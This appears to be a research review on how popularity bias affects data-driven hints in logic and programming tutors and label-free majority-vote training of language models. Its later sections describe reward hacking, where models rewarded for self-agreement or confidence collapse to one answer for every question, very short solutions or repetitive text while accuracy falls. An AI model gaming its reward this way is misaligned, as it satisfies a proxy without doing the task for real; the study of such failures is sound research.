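In logic, a valid but unnecessary step wastes time but doesn't stop the student from finishing. Price and colleagues describe logic, physics and probability as subjects in which taking one valid step never rules out another, and a complete solution stays complete if it contains extra facts. With invalid lines excluded, the main remaining effect of popularity was to favour common but inefficient steps.

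In *Toward the extraction of production rules for solving logic proofs*, Barnes and Stamper (2007) found that students often preferred the disjunctive syllogism rule, even though it led to longer proofs. Maniktala and colleagues later reported that some unproductive steps in their logic tutor were common and some productive ones rare, so frequency alone couldn't identify the productive steps.

They also noted that the original values can't show whether a state is on an efficient route to a solution. In their revision, the reward for reaching the goal falls by a fixed amount for each extra step in the proof, so that the shortest solution earns 100 and one of median length earns 80. In one example, solutions of four, five and eight steps earn 100, 95 and 80, whereas the original method gives all three 100 and subtracts only 1 per step. The revision also replaces the best action in the formula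 with an average over all the moves students made. Inefficient solutions therefore earn less, but the value of each state still depends on how many students made each move.

Programming tutors usually have no comparable way to check unfinished work. A program with a missing block and a program with a wrong block both fail to solve the maze, and an extra block can break a program that worked. The version that Piech and colleagues tested has no penalty for errors. After a wrong edit, only the later behaviour of the students who made it can lower the value of the resulting program, and those students often share a misconception.

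Some systems add information from outside the student records. Piech and colleagues describe a method by Rivers and Koedinger that combines a program's popularity with its score on automatic tests and its distance from a correct answer. *Recommender system for learning SQL using hints* (2018) describes adding ideal solutions to the graph in a tutor for a database language, mainly so that new exercises have hints before any students have tried them. The graph then contains at least one correct route even if no student solves the exercise.

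### Favouring common steps on purpose

In their 2007 paper, Barnes and Stamper also proposed a version of the method that would deliberately favour popular steps by giving high rewards to successful paths that many students had taken. They based the idea on the psychologist Vygotsky's theory that people most easily learn things close to what they already know. A step that many students take is probably one that many understand, whereas the shortest proof may be too advanced for someone who is stuck. They presented this version as a possibility and planned to study its effect on learning.

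Their argument changes what counts as popularity bias. If a hint is meant to teach, a common step may deserve a higher value than a more efficient one that the student can't follow. The proposal also limits the reward to successful paths, so a popular error that doesn't lead to a solution would not receive it.

Stamper later removed that limit with a method for records that don't show whether students solved the problem. He intended it for subjects such as programming, where it can be hard to check automatically whether an answer is complete and correct. The method scores the last state of each attempt. Each statement in that state adds 5 points if it appeared in at least eight of the 523 attempts, and subtracts 1 if it appeared in fewer. Known errors receive −2. Value iteration then spreads these scores backwards through the graph, as it did with the reward for reaching the goal.

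To test the method, Stamper compared its recommendations with those of the original method in the 180 valid states with more than one way to continue. The recommendations matched in 163. In the other 17, logic instructors preferred the new method's recommendation nine times and the original's four times, and judged the rest equivalent. This difference is too small to show that either method is better.

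The test also favoured a reward based on frequency, because the tutor had already identified invalid lines and an instructor had confirmed that the statements above the threshold were reasonable to find in a solution. Without those checks, any mistake shared by eight students would have counted as evidence of a good answer. The wrong edit made by 60 of the 100 programming students would have passed the same threshold and earned 5 points.

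### Adding new students to the records

Barnes and Stamper also proposed updating the values as more students used the tutor. The software would add each new step to the database, along with the tutor's judgement of whether it was correct, and periodically rerun the calculation. Before accepting an update, someone could check that unusual solutions hadn't replaced good existing ones.

That check is meant for the problem of lone students, and a common but inefficient step could easily pass it. The updates also change what the counts measure. Once the tutor gives hints, some students will take a step because the software suggested it, and they will be counted in the records with students who chose it unaided. The tutor's judgement that the step was valid doesn't show why the student took it.

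## How often did popular student steps disagree with experts?

Piech and colleagues compared popular student steps with teachers' advice on two of the Hour of Code puzzles. The step that successful students most often took next agreed with the advice for 81.1% of submissions on the easier puzzle, but only 49.0% on the harder one.

### Two puzzles and seven educators

The records run from December 2013 to March 2014. The first puzzle, number 4 of 20 in the course, needs only a short series of moves and turns, and 509,405 students in the data worked on it. The second, number 18, needs an if/else choice inside a loop, and 263,569 students in the data worked on it. Correct solutions take only a few lines, but students submitted 10,293 different programs for the first puzzle and 79,553 for the second.

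The website saved a program each time a student ran it, so one saved version could differ from the next by several edits. Piech and colleagues filled each gap with the most likely series of single edits, based on data from students who had run their programs after every edit. They did this for every method they compared.

Seven educators supplied the gold labels for 225 programs from the first puzzle and 268 from the second. Their agreement was 0.58 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They discussed every conflict, and where they still disagreed, the researchers accepted more than one next step as correct. A popular step therefore counted as wrong only if it matched none of the accepted answers. The labels record what the educators would advise, which may differ from what would help a student learn.

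Each method had to name a next step for every labelled program. Its accuracy was

accuracy = Σ λ(k) δ(k) / Σ λ(k),

where λ(k) is the number of students who submitted program k, and δ(k) is 1 if the method's suggestion matched an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. Common programs therefore dominate the score. If 900 students submitted one program, 60 a second and 40 a third, a method that was right only about the first would score 90%.

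| Method | How it chooses the next step | First puzzle | Second puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Expected success | The step after which the largest share of students finished | 77.9% | 56.2% |
| Value iteration | The next program with the highest value, based on students' usual moves | 80.5% | 47.6% |
| Most common next step | The step that most successful students took | 81.1% | 49.0% |
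| Ability model | A vote that gives more weight to students it rates as able | 88.4% | 63.3% |
| Poisson Path | The first step on a route through much-visited programs | 95.9% | 84.6% |

Value iteration did slightly worse than a simple count of next steps on both puzzles, so calculating values for the whole graph brought no benefit here. Piech and colleagues chose its discount factor to maximise its accuracy on the first puzzle, so its 80.5% there may be too high, and a different setting might have improved its result on the second. A program that used no student records scored 86.3% on the first puzzle. It compared the student's program with the one correct sequence of commands and suggested fixing the first difference.

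Expected success doesn't favor an edit for being common, but it still did poorly. It relies on the outcomes of the students who made each edit, and a rare edit may have very few of them. If only one student makes a strange edit and later solves the puzzle, that edit has a perfect success rate.

### Wrong more often on rare programs

On the first puzzle, the most popular next step was wrong for over 51% of the labelled programs, or about 115 of the 225. For 34% of them, the wrong step was more than three times as popular as any step the educators recommended.

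These figures are consistent with the 81.1% in the table because they count each program once, however many students submitted it. Most students were at common programs, where the majority usually agreed with the educators. The misleading majorities were mostly at less common programs, which together made up roughly a fifth of submissions. A student at one of those programs is more likely to have made a mistake, and so to need a hint.

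Skalse and Abate's condition for learning from behaviour requires the best action to be the most common one in every state. If we accept the educators' advice as the best available, the first puzzle violates this condition at more than half of the labelled programs. The 34% also matters for any system that multiplies a step's value by the share of students who took it, because at those programs a recommended step would need more than three times the value of the popular wrong one to rank above it.

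### Who reaches a mistaken program

Piech and colleagues attribute these failures to the students who reach a mistaken program being a biased sample of the class. Many of them got there through a misconception that also affects their next step. For instance, most students who reached the program that crashes the figure into a wall changed the turn instead of deleting the extra move.

A hypothetical class of 1,000 students shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose 200 have a misconception, and half of those write the crashing program. Of the other 800, only 1% write it, by a slip. Of the 108 students who write the program, 100 then have the misconception, although only a fifth of the class does. If 80 of those 100 and one of the other eight change the turn, the wrong edit gets 75% of the moves, and it would get the same share in a class of a million with the same habits.

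The ability model's results support this explanation. The model estimates each student's ability along with the correct next steps, and gives more weight to the more able students. Its accuracy was 88.4% on the first puzzle and 63.3% on the second, compared with 81.1% and 49.0% for the simple count. However, the model infers ability without knowing the right answers, so students who make the same error can make one another look able.

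Too little data may still explain part of the failure, especially on the second puzzle, which averaged about 16 submissions per distinct program, compared with about 111 on the first. Piech and colleagues report that both the number of students and the share who took reasonable next steps fell sharply outside the most common programs. Because these two problems occur together, we can't tell from the overall scores how much each contributed. The crashing program is better evidence for their explanation, since many students wrote it and most still chose the wrong repair.

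### Why another popularity count worked

The Poisson Path also relies on popularity, but it counts how many successful students passed through each program at any point, wherever they came from. It then considers every route from the current program to a correct solution and chooses the one with the smallest total cost,

cost = Σ 1/λ(x),

where the sum runs over the programs on the route and λ(x) is the number of successful students who passed through program x. The name comes from the Poisson process, a standard model of events that occur at random at a steady rate. The method treats λ(x) as the rate at which students produce a program, so 1/λ(x) represents the expected time to produce it. The hint is the first step on the cheapest route.

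Suppose everyone in the hypothetical class eventually solves the puzzle. Deleting the extra move leads to a program that 900 students passed through, most of whom never hit the wall. Changing the turn leads to one that only 81 students saw. Their costs are 1/900 (about 0.001) and 1/81 (about 0.012). The correct repair, deleting the move, therefore has a much lower cost, even though only 27 of the 108 students at the crashing program chose it. Unlike transition counts, state counts reflect the judgement of students who never made the mistake.

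Choosing the most popular neighbouring program would not work, because the most popular program of all is the empty one. A student who followed such hints would often delete useful work. The Poisson Path avoids this by considering the whole route to a solution. Rivers and Koedinger's method deals with it differently, by scoring each possible next program n as

score(n) = θ₀ × popularity + θ₁ × (1 − distance from a correct answer) + θ₂ × test score,

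where the θs are weights. In Piech and colleagues' version, it agreed with the educators on 72.9% of submissions for the first puzzle and 78.2% for the second. It often told students on the first puzzle to undo something useful, but on the second it did far better than value iteration. Its weights, like value iteration's discount factor, were those that worked best on the first puzzle.

A second route-finding method, the Independent Probable Path, calculates the share of successful students who passed through each program on a route, multiplies these shares, and picks the route with the largest product. It scored 95.5% and 83.3%, almost the same as the Poisson Path, so their success does not depend on the exact formula.

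A method based on state counts can still recommend a mistake if a large part of the class makes it. For the hundred programming students, the wrong program scores 1/60 and the right one 1/20. The method prefers the route with the lower total, so if the two routes are otherwise equal, it recommends the wrong program. Counting only the students who went on to solve the puzzle changes the scores to 1/6 and 1/18, and the method then recommends the right program.

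Without this filter, which is one automatic check per student, the Poisson Path's accuracy on the real data fell by about 24 and 16 percentage points, to 72.2% and 68.3%.

The filter alone was not enough, since the method that picks the most common next step also counts only successful students and reached just 49.0% on the second puzzle. When the Poisson Path used state counts without the filter, it did worse than value iteration on the first puzzle, though it remained about 21 points ahead on the second. Leaving out the step that fills gaps between saved programs reduced the Poisson Path's accuracy to 86.8% on the first puzzle and 70.5% on the second.

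The Poisson Path was nearly as accurate with data from about 2,000 students as with data from hundreds of thousands. Piech and colleagues found this by repeating the analysis with random samples of students, starting with two and doubling the number each time.

They also found a sign, independent of the educators' opinions, that much-visited routes are useful. They added up 1/λ(x) for the programs each student had written and compared the total with whether the student solved the next puzzle. After the first puzzle, students with the least typical routes had a 58% chance of solving the next one, compared with 95% for students with the most typical routes. Even among students who had solved the first puzzle, the gap was 25 percentage points. This correlation does not show that sending a struggling student along a typical route would help, because abler students may be more likely to take such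 routes.

### More solutions, but not always better hints

In later work on programming hints, more data has sometimes failed to help for a different reason. *The Impact of Data Quantity and Source on the Quality of Data-Driven Hints* (Price, Zhi and colleagues, 2018) tested SourceCheck, which finds the past correct solution closest to a student's program and suggests edits towards it. Three tutors wrote hints for 98 real help requests, and a SourceCheck hint counted as good if it matched one that at least two tutors considered valid. Hint quality stopped improving after 15 to 20 past solutions, then fell slightly on the two larger problems, which used block-based code.

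Price and colleagues suspect that unusual solutions caused that fall. As the collection grows, so does the chance that the closest match to a struggling student's program contains unnecessary code or an odd design choice. A shared misconception is an unlikely cause, because every past solution was correct. Weighting each hint by a vote among the ten closest solutions raised the final quality score on the two larger problems by 19.1% and 15.4%, and made the late decline smaller. The vote made almost no difference on three of the five shorter problems, which were written in Python, and quality on those three was still rising when the data ran out.

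One Python problem shows that a correct and fairly popular solution can still be a poor source of hints, so filtering for correctness isn't enough. Students had to find the last character of a piece of text, and 35.3% of past solutions used a compact Python shortcut. The tutors never suggested this shortcut to struggling students and preferred a more explicit version. SourceCheck often chose the shortcut because it was shorter. This evidence comes from only seven requests for help.

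An expert's solutions could often produce hints at least as good as those based on student data. For each of the larger problems, one researcher spent 60 to 90 minutes writing a template that generated around a thousand correct solutions. Hints based on these solutions scored higher than hints based on student data, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researcher had used the students' solutions as a reference, so the comparison doesn't show what an expert would have produced without them.

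*A Comparison of the Quality of Data-Driven Programming Hint Generation Algorithms* (Price, Dong and colleagues, 2019) tested six algorithms on 112 requests for help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tutors' own first suggestions scored about 0.8. The best algorithm scored 0.38 on the block-based problems and 0.51 on the Python ones. An adaptation of the Hint Factory scored 0.24 and 0.10, though its Python score rose to 0.48 when hints that contained only part of a tutor's suggestion also counted. The comparison did not include the Poisson Path, so it can't show whether that method's advantage holds beyond the two Hour of Code puzzles.

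Rivers and Koedinger's ITAP was the best algorithm on the Python problems. It had an advantage over the others because it was built specifically for Python and could run automatic tests on programs. When partial matches counted, it came fairly close to the tutors, scoring 0.71 to their 0.84.

All six algorithms tended to do worse when a student's program was unlike the correct solutions in the records. The rank correlation between how unusual a program was and how hard it was to give a good hint for it was 0.36 on the block-based problems and 0.43 on the Python ones. This agrees with Piech and colleagues' results for less common programs. However, unusual programs also tended to be longer, and the algorithms had fewer similar examples to learn from, so the correlation isn't direct evidence of shared misconceptions.

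There is no comparable count of popular but unproductive steps in logic proofs. In one example from Maniktala and colleagues, the four steps that an expert judged unproductive were also rare, so their rarity would have identified them. The researchers mention exceptions but do not report how many, and they consider the 72,560 different states in their records too many for a panel of experts to grade.

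### Whether the hints helped students

A hint can help students even if an expert would have chosen a different one. Stamper and colleagues (2013) tested the Hint Factory in a controlled experiment in university logic courses, where three instructors each taught one semester with hints and one without. Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that students with hints tried and finished significantly more proofs, and that fewer of them gave up on the tutor. They also did better in the course, according to Price and colleagues.

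This is good evidence that hints from student records can help, but we can learn little from it about popularity bias. The experiment compared these hints with no hints, so it can't show whether hints that relied less on popular steps would have worked better. The logic tutor also checked every line, which kept invalid steps out of the hints however common they were. A bad programming hint may do more harm. In the 2019 comparison, Price and colleagues cite their earlier finding that even one poor hint can discourage a student from asking for help again.

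By publication, Piech and colleagues had begun a more direct test, but their paper does not include the results. Thousands of students were to receive hints based on the Poisson Path, hints written by people, or placebo hints. Piech and colleagues also acknowledge that directing students towards the answer may not be the best way to teach, since people learn from struggling with a problem. They consider this approach suitable for the Hour of Code because the course mainly aims to interest beginners in programming.

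Marwan and Price later wrote in *iSnap* that few controlled studies had measured how data-driven hints affect students' performance and learning, despite the effort put into algorithms for these hints.

In 2026, Tithi and colleagues wrote that the field had moved beyond suggesting single next steps to giving hints about intermediate goals and predicting when a student needs help. They wrote that methods like the Hint Factory are limited mainly by their need for past data and their poor coverage of unusual programs. This is closer to the older view that such methods lack data than to the explanation based on biased groups of students.

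Language models can write hints without student records. In a 2025 evaluation that Tithi and colleagues cite, such hints for logic proofs were 75% accurate but often failed to direct students towards the best solution. In another study, having GPT-4 check its own explanations removed many errors. The review treats combining language models with records of real students' work as an open problem.

None of these comparisons measured what happens when students follow popular hints and their work is then used to generate later hints. In both of their studies of hint quality, Price and colleagues avoided this problem for the algorithms they ran by training them only on work by students who had never asked for a hint. ITAP's hints in the 2019 comparison came instead from its original use in class. Its collection of solutions had grown as students submitted their work, and may have included some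 from students who had received its hints. Price and colleagues mention this as a difference from the other algorithms but did not test whether it made later hints better or worse.

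## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority?

When a language model learns from a vote among its own answers, every update changes the model and therefore the next vote. Student records differ because the tutoring software does not train the students who produce them, at least until it starts giving hints. Training on these votes has raised scores on mathematics tests almost as much as training on the correct answers does, but some long runs have ended with a model that gives the same answer to every question.

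### How the training works

*TTRL* trains a model on test questions without their correct answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. To save computation, training uses only 32 of these solutions. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. An update then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. The updated model answers again, and a new vote gives a new pseudo-label.

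The update compares each solution's reward with the average for the same question. If 20 of the 32 solutions match the pseudo-label, the average reward is 0.625, so a matching solution's reward is 0.375 above average and any other's is 0.625 below. If all 32 match, every reward equals the average, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

The researchers trained each model separately on each of four tests and then measured its accuracy on the same questions. AIME 2024 has 30 hard problems from a school mathematics competition, AMC has 83 easier ones, and MATH-500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of sampled solutions that were correct before and after training.

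| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
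| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Scores rose a lot in mathematics but only a little in science, where one fell. This may be partly because GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so wrong answers are spread across only a few options. The researchers also tried six other models on the mathematics tests. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already had extensive training in reasoning, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, but Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% to 0.

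Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 almost as fast when rewarded for matching its own majority vote as when trained on the correct answers to the same questions. Training it on one test also raised its scores on the others, so it had done more than settle on answers to particular questions.

Some of the gain probably came from something other than better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. If mathematical ability had been its main limitation, it would have done much better on the easiest problems. Training raised accuracy by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. The average solution to the easiest problems also shrank from 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, to 624. The model may have learned to finish its work and state an answer. Majority voting can reward this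 because a solution with no final answer can't match the majority.

### One question at a time

If we consider a single question by itself, we can calculate how a vote changes the shares of its answers. The calculation comes from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, who start from a standard training objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best solution gives each answer a the new probability

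p′(a) ∝ p(a) exp(η r(a)),

where p(a) is its current probability, r(a) is its reward and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time, and scattered other answers the remaining 25%. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote and gets the reward of 1. If η is 0.5, the update multiplies its probability by e^0.5, about 1.65, which gives it a weight of 0.66. The other answers keep their combined weight of 0.60, so after rescaling, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.66/1.26, or about 52%.

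| Updates | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 89% | 6% | 5% |

If we swap the first two shares, the correct answer reaches 89% and the wrong one falls to 6%. The formula does not depend on which answer is true, so a lead of five percentage points decides the outcome.

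He et al. prove that the first majority answer ends up with all the probability, provided that it keeps winning the vote and every update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. In real training, each update takes only a small step towards its ideal solution, so the process would need more than five updates.

Chance can still change the outcome when the lead is small. With 64 samples, the correct answer in this example would win the first vote about 30% of the time. If it did, the update would raise its probability to 47% and lower the wrong answer's to 33%, and the correct answer would be the favourite in every later vote. With a thousand samples, the correct answer would win the first vote only about 3% of the time.

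The penalty in this calculation is measured from the current model, so it moves with the model and never stops the drift. A strong enough penalty measured from the original model would stop it, and the wrong answer in the example would stay at 52% however long training lasted. However, researchers often make the penalty very weak.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. They rewarded confidence instead of agreement, but under their theory both rewards should have the same effect. In 22 of the 25 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

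They also trained the model on six problems, again separately, for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems it had not trained on nevertheless changed from wrong to right. Those two had also changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were unusually easy to correct. Even so, training on some questions must have affected the answers to others.

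In *TTRL*, after training on AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points above the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. If the model had only learned to give its original majority answer to each question, its accuracy would have equalled that of the original vote. Training on one question changes the model's answers to others, which is also why many wrong labels can do little harm.

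### The same answer to every question

Convergence on the first majority can't explain collapse either, because it would leave a model about as accurate as its first majority vote. For the model to collapse, the majority answers have to change.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed such a change in longer runs (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025). Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, uses the same majority-vote reward as TTRL, but they applied it mainly to large training sets and tested the model on other questions. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

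On all three training sets, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. With MATH and the past AIME problems, the peak was essentially the same as with training on correct answers. With DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. That peak was about 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also led to a collapse.

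After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered "1" to every question, along with a few meaningless words or symbols. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, the original model began to work through the problem, but the collapsed model wrote "espionage" and the answer 1.

The reward measures only whether a model's answers to a question agree, so a model that always answers "1" gets the maximum reward every time. Shafayat and colleagues point this out, and they expect training to find this solution when it is easier than learning to solve the problems.

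The timing supports their explanation. At 16 problems a step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy began to fall before the model had trained on every problem once. Repeated votes on the same problems therefore can't have caused the fall. The model must have learned something from each problem that made its answers to new problems more uniform.

Shafayat and colleagues found further evidence for this in a second experiment, where they took a vote among the original model's answers and used the results as fixed labels throughout training. The model reached similar accuracy without collapsing. With fixed labels, it could no longer earn a high reward by answering "1" to every question, because that answer was rewarded only where the original majority was 1.

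The difficulty of the problems also mattered. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy did not collapse in three passes. This held whether they chose the problems by the model's true success rate or by how strongly its answers agreed. Three passes through a third of the set take about as many steps as one pass through all of it, so the comparison is fair. However, the reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and the researchers say longer training could still cause a collapse.

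Collapse can leave much of a model's ability intact. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two solutions by Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams to prepare a sugar solution, but gave its final answer as 0. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The reward depended only on the final answers, and every sample agreed on 0.

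This differs from a popular mistake in student records, where many people already hold the misconception before anyone counts their moves. Few of these questions can have had 0 or 1 as their most common answer at the start. Rewarding agreement made that answer common enough to win every vote.

### What predicts when a run turns

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on correct answers, or better. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing some settings, especially the batch size and the number of samples, delayed the fall, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination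 of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

They conclude that when a model collapses depends mainly on how well its confidence matches its correctness before training. They propose measuring this match by the number of training steps before collapse, and they report that this number predicts how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. Because getting the number requires training the model until it collapses, it can help to compare models or choose one for further training, but it can't give early warning of collapse in a run already under way.

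Agreement among the samples is easy to track during a run but is a poor measure of progress. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with votes and with correct answers. The share of samples that gave the majority answer rose much faster with votes, without a matching improvement in accuracy. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, the reward and the model's distance from its original behaviour both jumped suddenly when accuracy fell. Such a jump could be used as a signal to stop the run, though some accuracy would already have been lost. Shafayat and colleagues found that checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of DAPO was enough to stop close to the peak.

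The number of questions may also matter. When Shafayat et al. trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They suggest that the model soon gave the same answer to a question every time, so all the rewards were equal and learning stopped. A large training set keeps supplying new questions on which the model's samples disagree, so a habit that makes answers more uniform can keep raising the reward. He et al. recommend limiting this kind of training to small sets, and report that a small set can prevent collapse even when the model's initial majority answer to every question is wrong.

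Training on a small set of problems did not prevent collapse in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, passing through them up to 240 times. The majority answers were almost all wrong from the start. Agreement among the samples rose steadily towards 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Because accuracy was so low to begin with, the rise in agreement is the more informative result. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which began at 0.3%, also collapsed on this test, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 6.1% to 17.4% with TTRL.

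### More samples and more cautious updates

Wang and colleagues' bound on chance variation also shows how much extra samples can help across a whole test. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the model's usual answer is wrong on 30% of questions, and its chance of being right on any question is at least 0.2 away from ½. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is then within 28 percentage points of 30% with 16 samples per question, within 8 points with 32, and within 0.6 points with 64.

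To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 samples per question. With more samples, pseudo-label accuracy fluctuated less from step to step, and the model's own accuracy rose more steadily. This fits the analysis, but one model on one test is a narrow basis for choosing the number of samples.

The proposed correction, PC-Dr.DPO, makes smaller updates when a vote is close. It pairs a solution that gives the chosen answer with one that doesn't, and trains the model to prefer the first. The weighting of pairs for each question depends on a setting equal to 2κ, where κ is the share of samples that give the most common answer. When κ is low, more weight goes to pairs that the model already ranks in the desired order, which need little further change. Suppose the model's preference for the chosen answer is 60% in one pair and 40% in another. The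 first pair gets about 1.25 times the weight of the second when κ is 0.9, and almost twice as much when κ is 0.3.

After the first round, the method favours answers whose solutions have recently become more likely, rather than choosing by a simple count. It also stores the solutions to any question on which all the samples agree. If a later vote on that question gives a different answer, the model trains on the stored solutions instead. This can stop it from forgetting a correct answer, but it can equally preserve a wrong answer on which all the samples agreed. In one test on MATH-500, removing the stored solutions lowered the final accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 58.4% to 56.3%.

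Wang and colleagues compared the method with TTRL and two other label-free methods, using five models and six tests. They report that it matched or beat the best of the three in 24 of the 30 model-test combinations. That total includes 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. Many of the differences were small, such as 53.0% against 52.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC.

The largest differences came on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on these questions from 39.5% to 10.9%, while the new method's cautious updates prevented this drop and raised accuracy to 45.3%. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, TTRL lowered accuracy from 53.6% to 46.0%, and the new method raised it to 64.7%.

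The new method never beat TTRL on AIME 2025, where every model had its lowest starting score. We would expect this if most errors there were wrong majorities, because a strong majority for a wrong answer makes κ high, and a high κ does not make the method more cautious.

### Rewarding confidence without a vote

Some methods reward a model for being confident in a single solution. These methods don't compare final answers, so they can also be used for tasks where a vote is impractical. He et al. compared four such rewards with majority voting, using the same model and training data. Two of the four use entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

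| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | An answer that matches most of the other samples | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Very short solutions |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy at each token | Repetitive text |
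| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the solution gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.35 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003. A model rewarded for this probability can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning. Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage, but the model can then raise the average by repeating an easily predicted phrase.

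These rewards also favour a popular error. In the earlier example, the wrong answer had a probability of 40% and the correct one 35%. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's current probability and η is again 0.5, each update raises every probability to the power 1.5 and rescales the results. After five updates, the wrong answer has a probability of about 73% and the correct one about 27%, if every other answer was rare at the start. The wrong answer gains probability more slowly than with a vote, because the correct answer also gets a fairly high reward, but after ten updates it has more than 99.9%.

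A majority vote counts all solutions that reach the same answer together, however they are worded. In practice, a confidence reward scores each complete text separately, so it can favour a wrong answer that the model always explains the same way over a correct answer that it explains in many ways.

Wang and colleagues tested one reward of this type, RENT, which favours low entropy. Training with RENT collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and test, compared with 3 for TTRL. The comparison isn't exact, because RENT used 8 samples per question while TTRL voted among 32 and trained on 8 of them. The result still agrees with He and colleagues' finding that rewards based on entropy fail sooner than majority voting.

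## Why do wrong majority labels often do so little damage?

For any single question, a majority vote can only return the answer that the model already gives most often. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of a model trained on such votes. The limit includes the average chance that a pseudo-label is wrong, which more training data doesn't reduce. But the limit describes the worst case, and training often goes much better.

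In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang measure how much of the gain from gold labels a model keeps when it trains on votes instead. If a model scores 50% before training, 70% after training on gold labels and 66% after training on votes, the votes recover 80% of the gain. In six comparisons from earlier papers that tested models on questions outside the training set, recovery ranged from 55% to 100% and averaged about 82%.

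They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which appeared in the training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of the 66, or about 20%. Sampling the same model a second time corrects only about 7% of wrong majorities by chance, so the model must have improved on these problems by training on other questions.

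### One update for many questions

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at whole updates instead of single questions. Each response has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters makes that response more likely. A training step multiplies each gradient by the response's reward minus the average reward for that question. It then adds up the results across the batch and moves the parameters once, which changes the model's answers to all questions.

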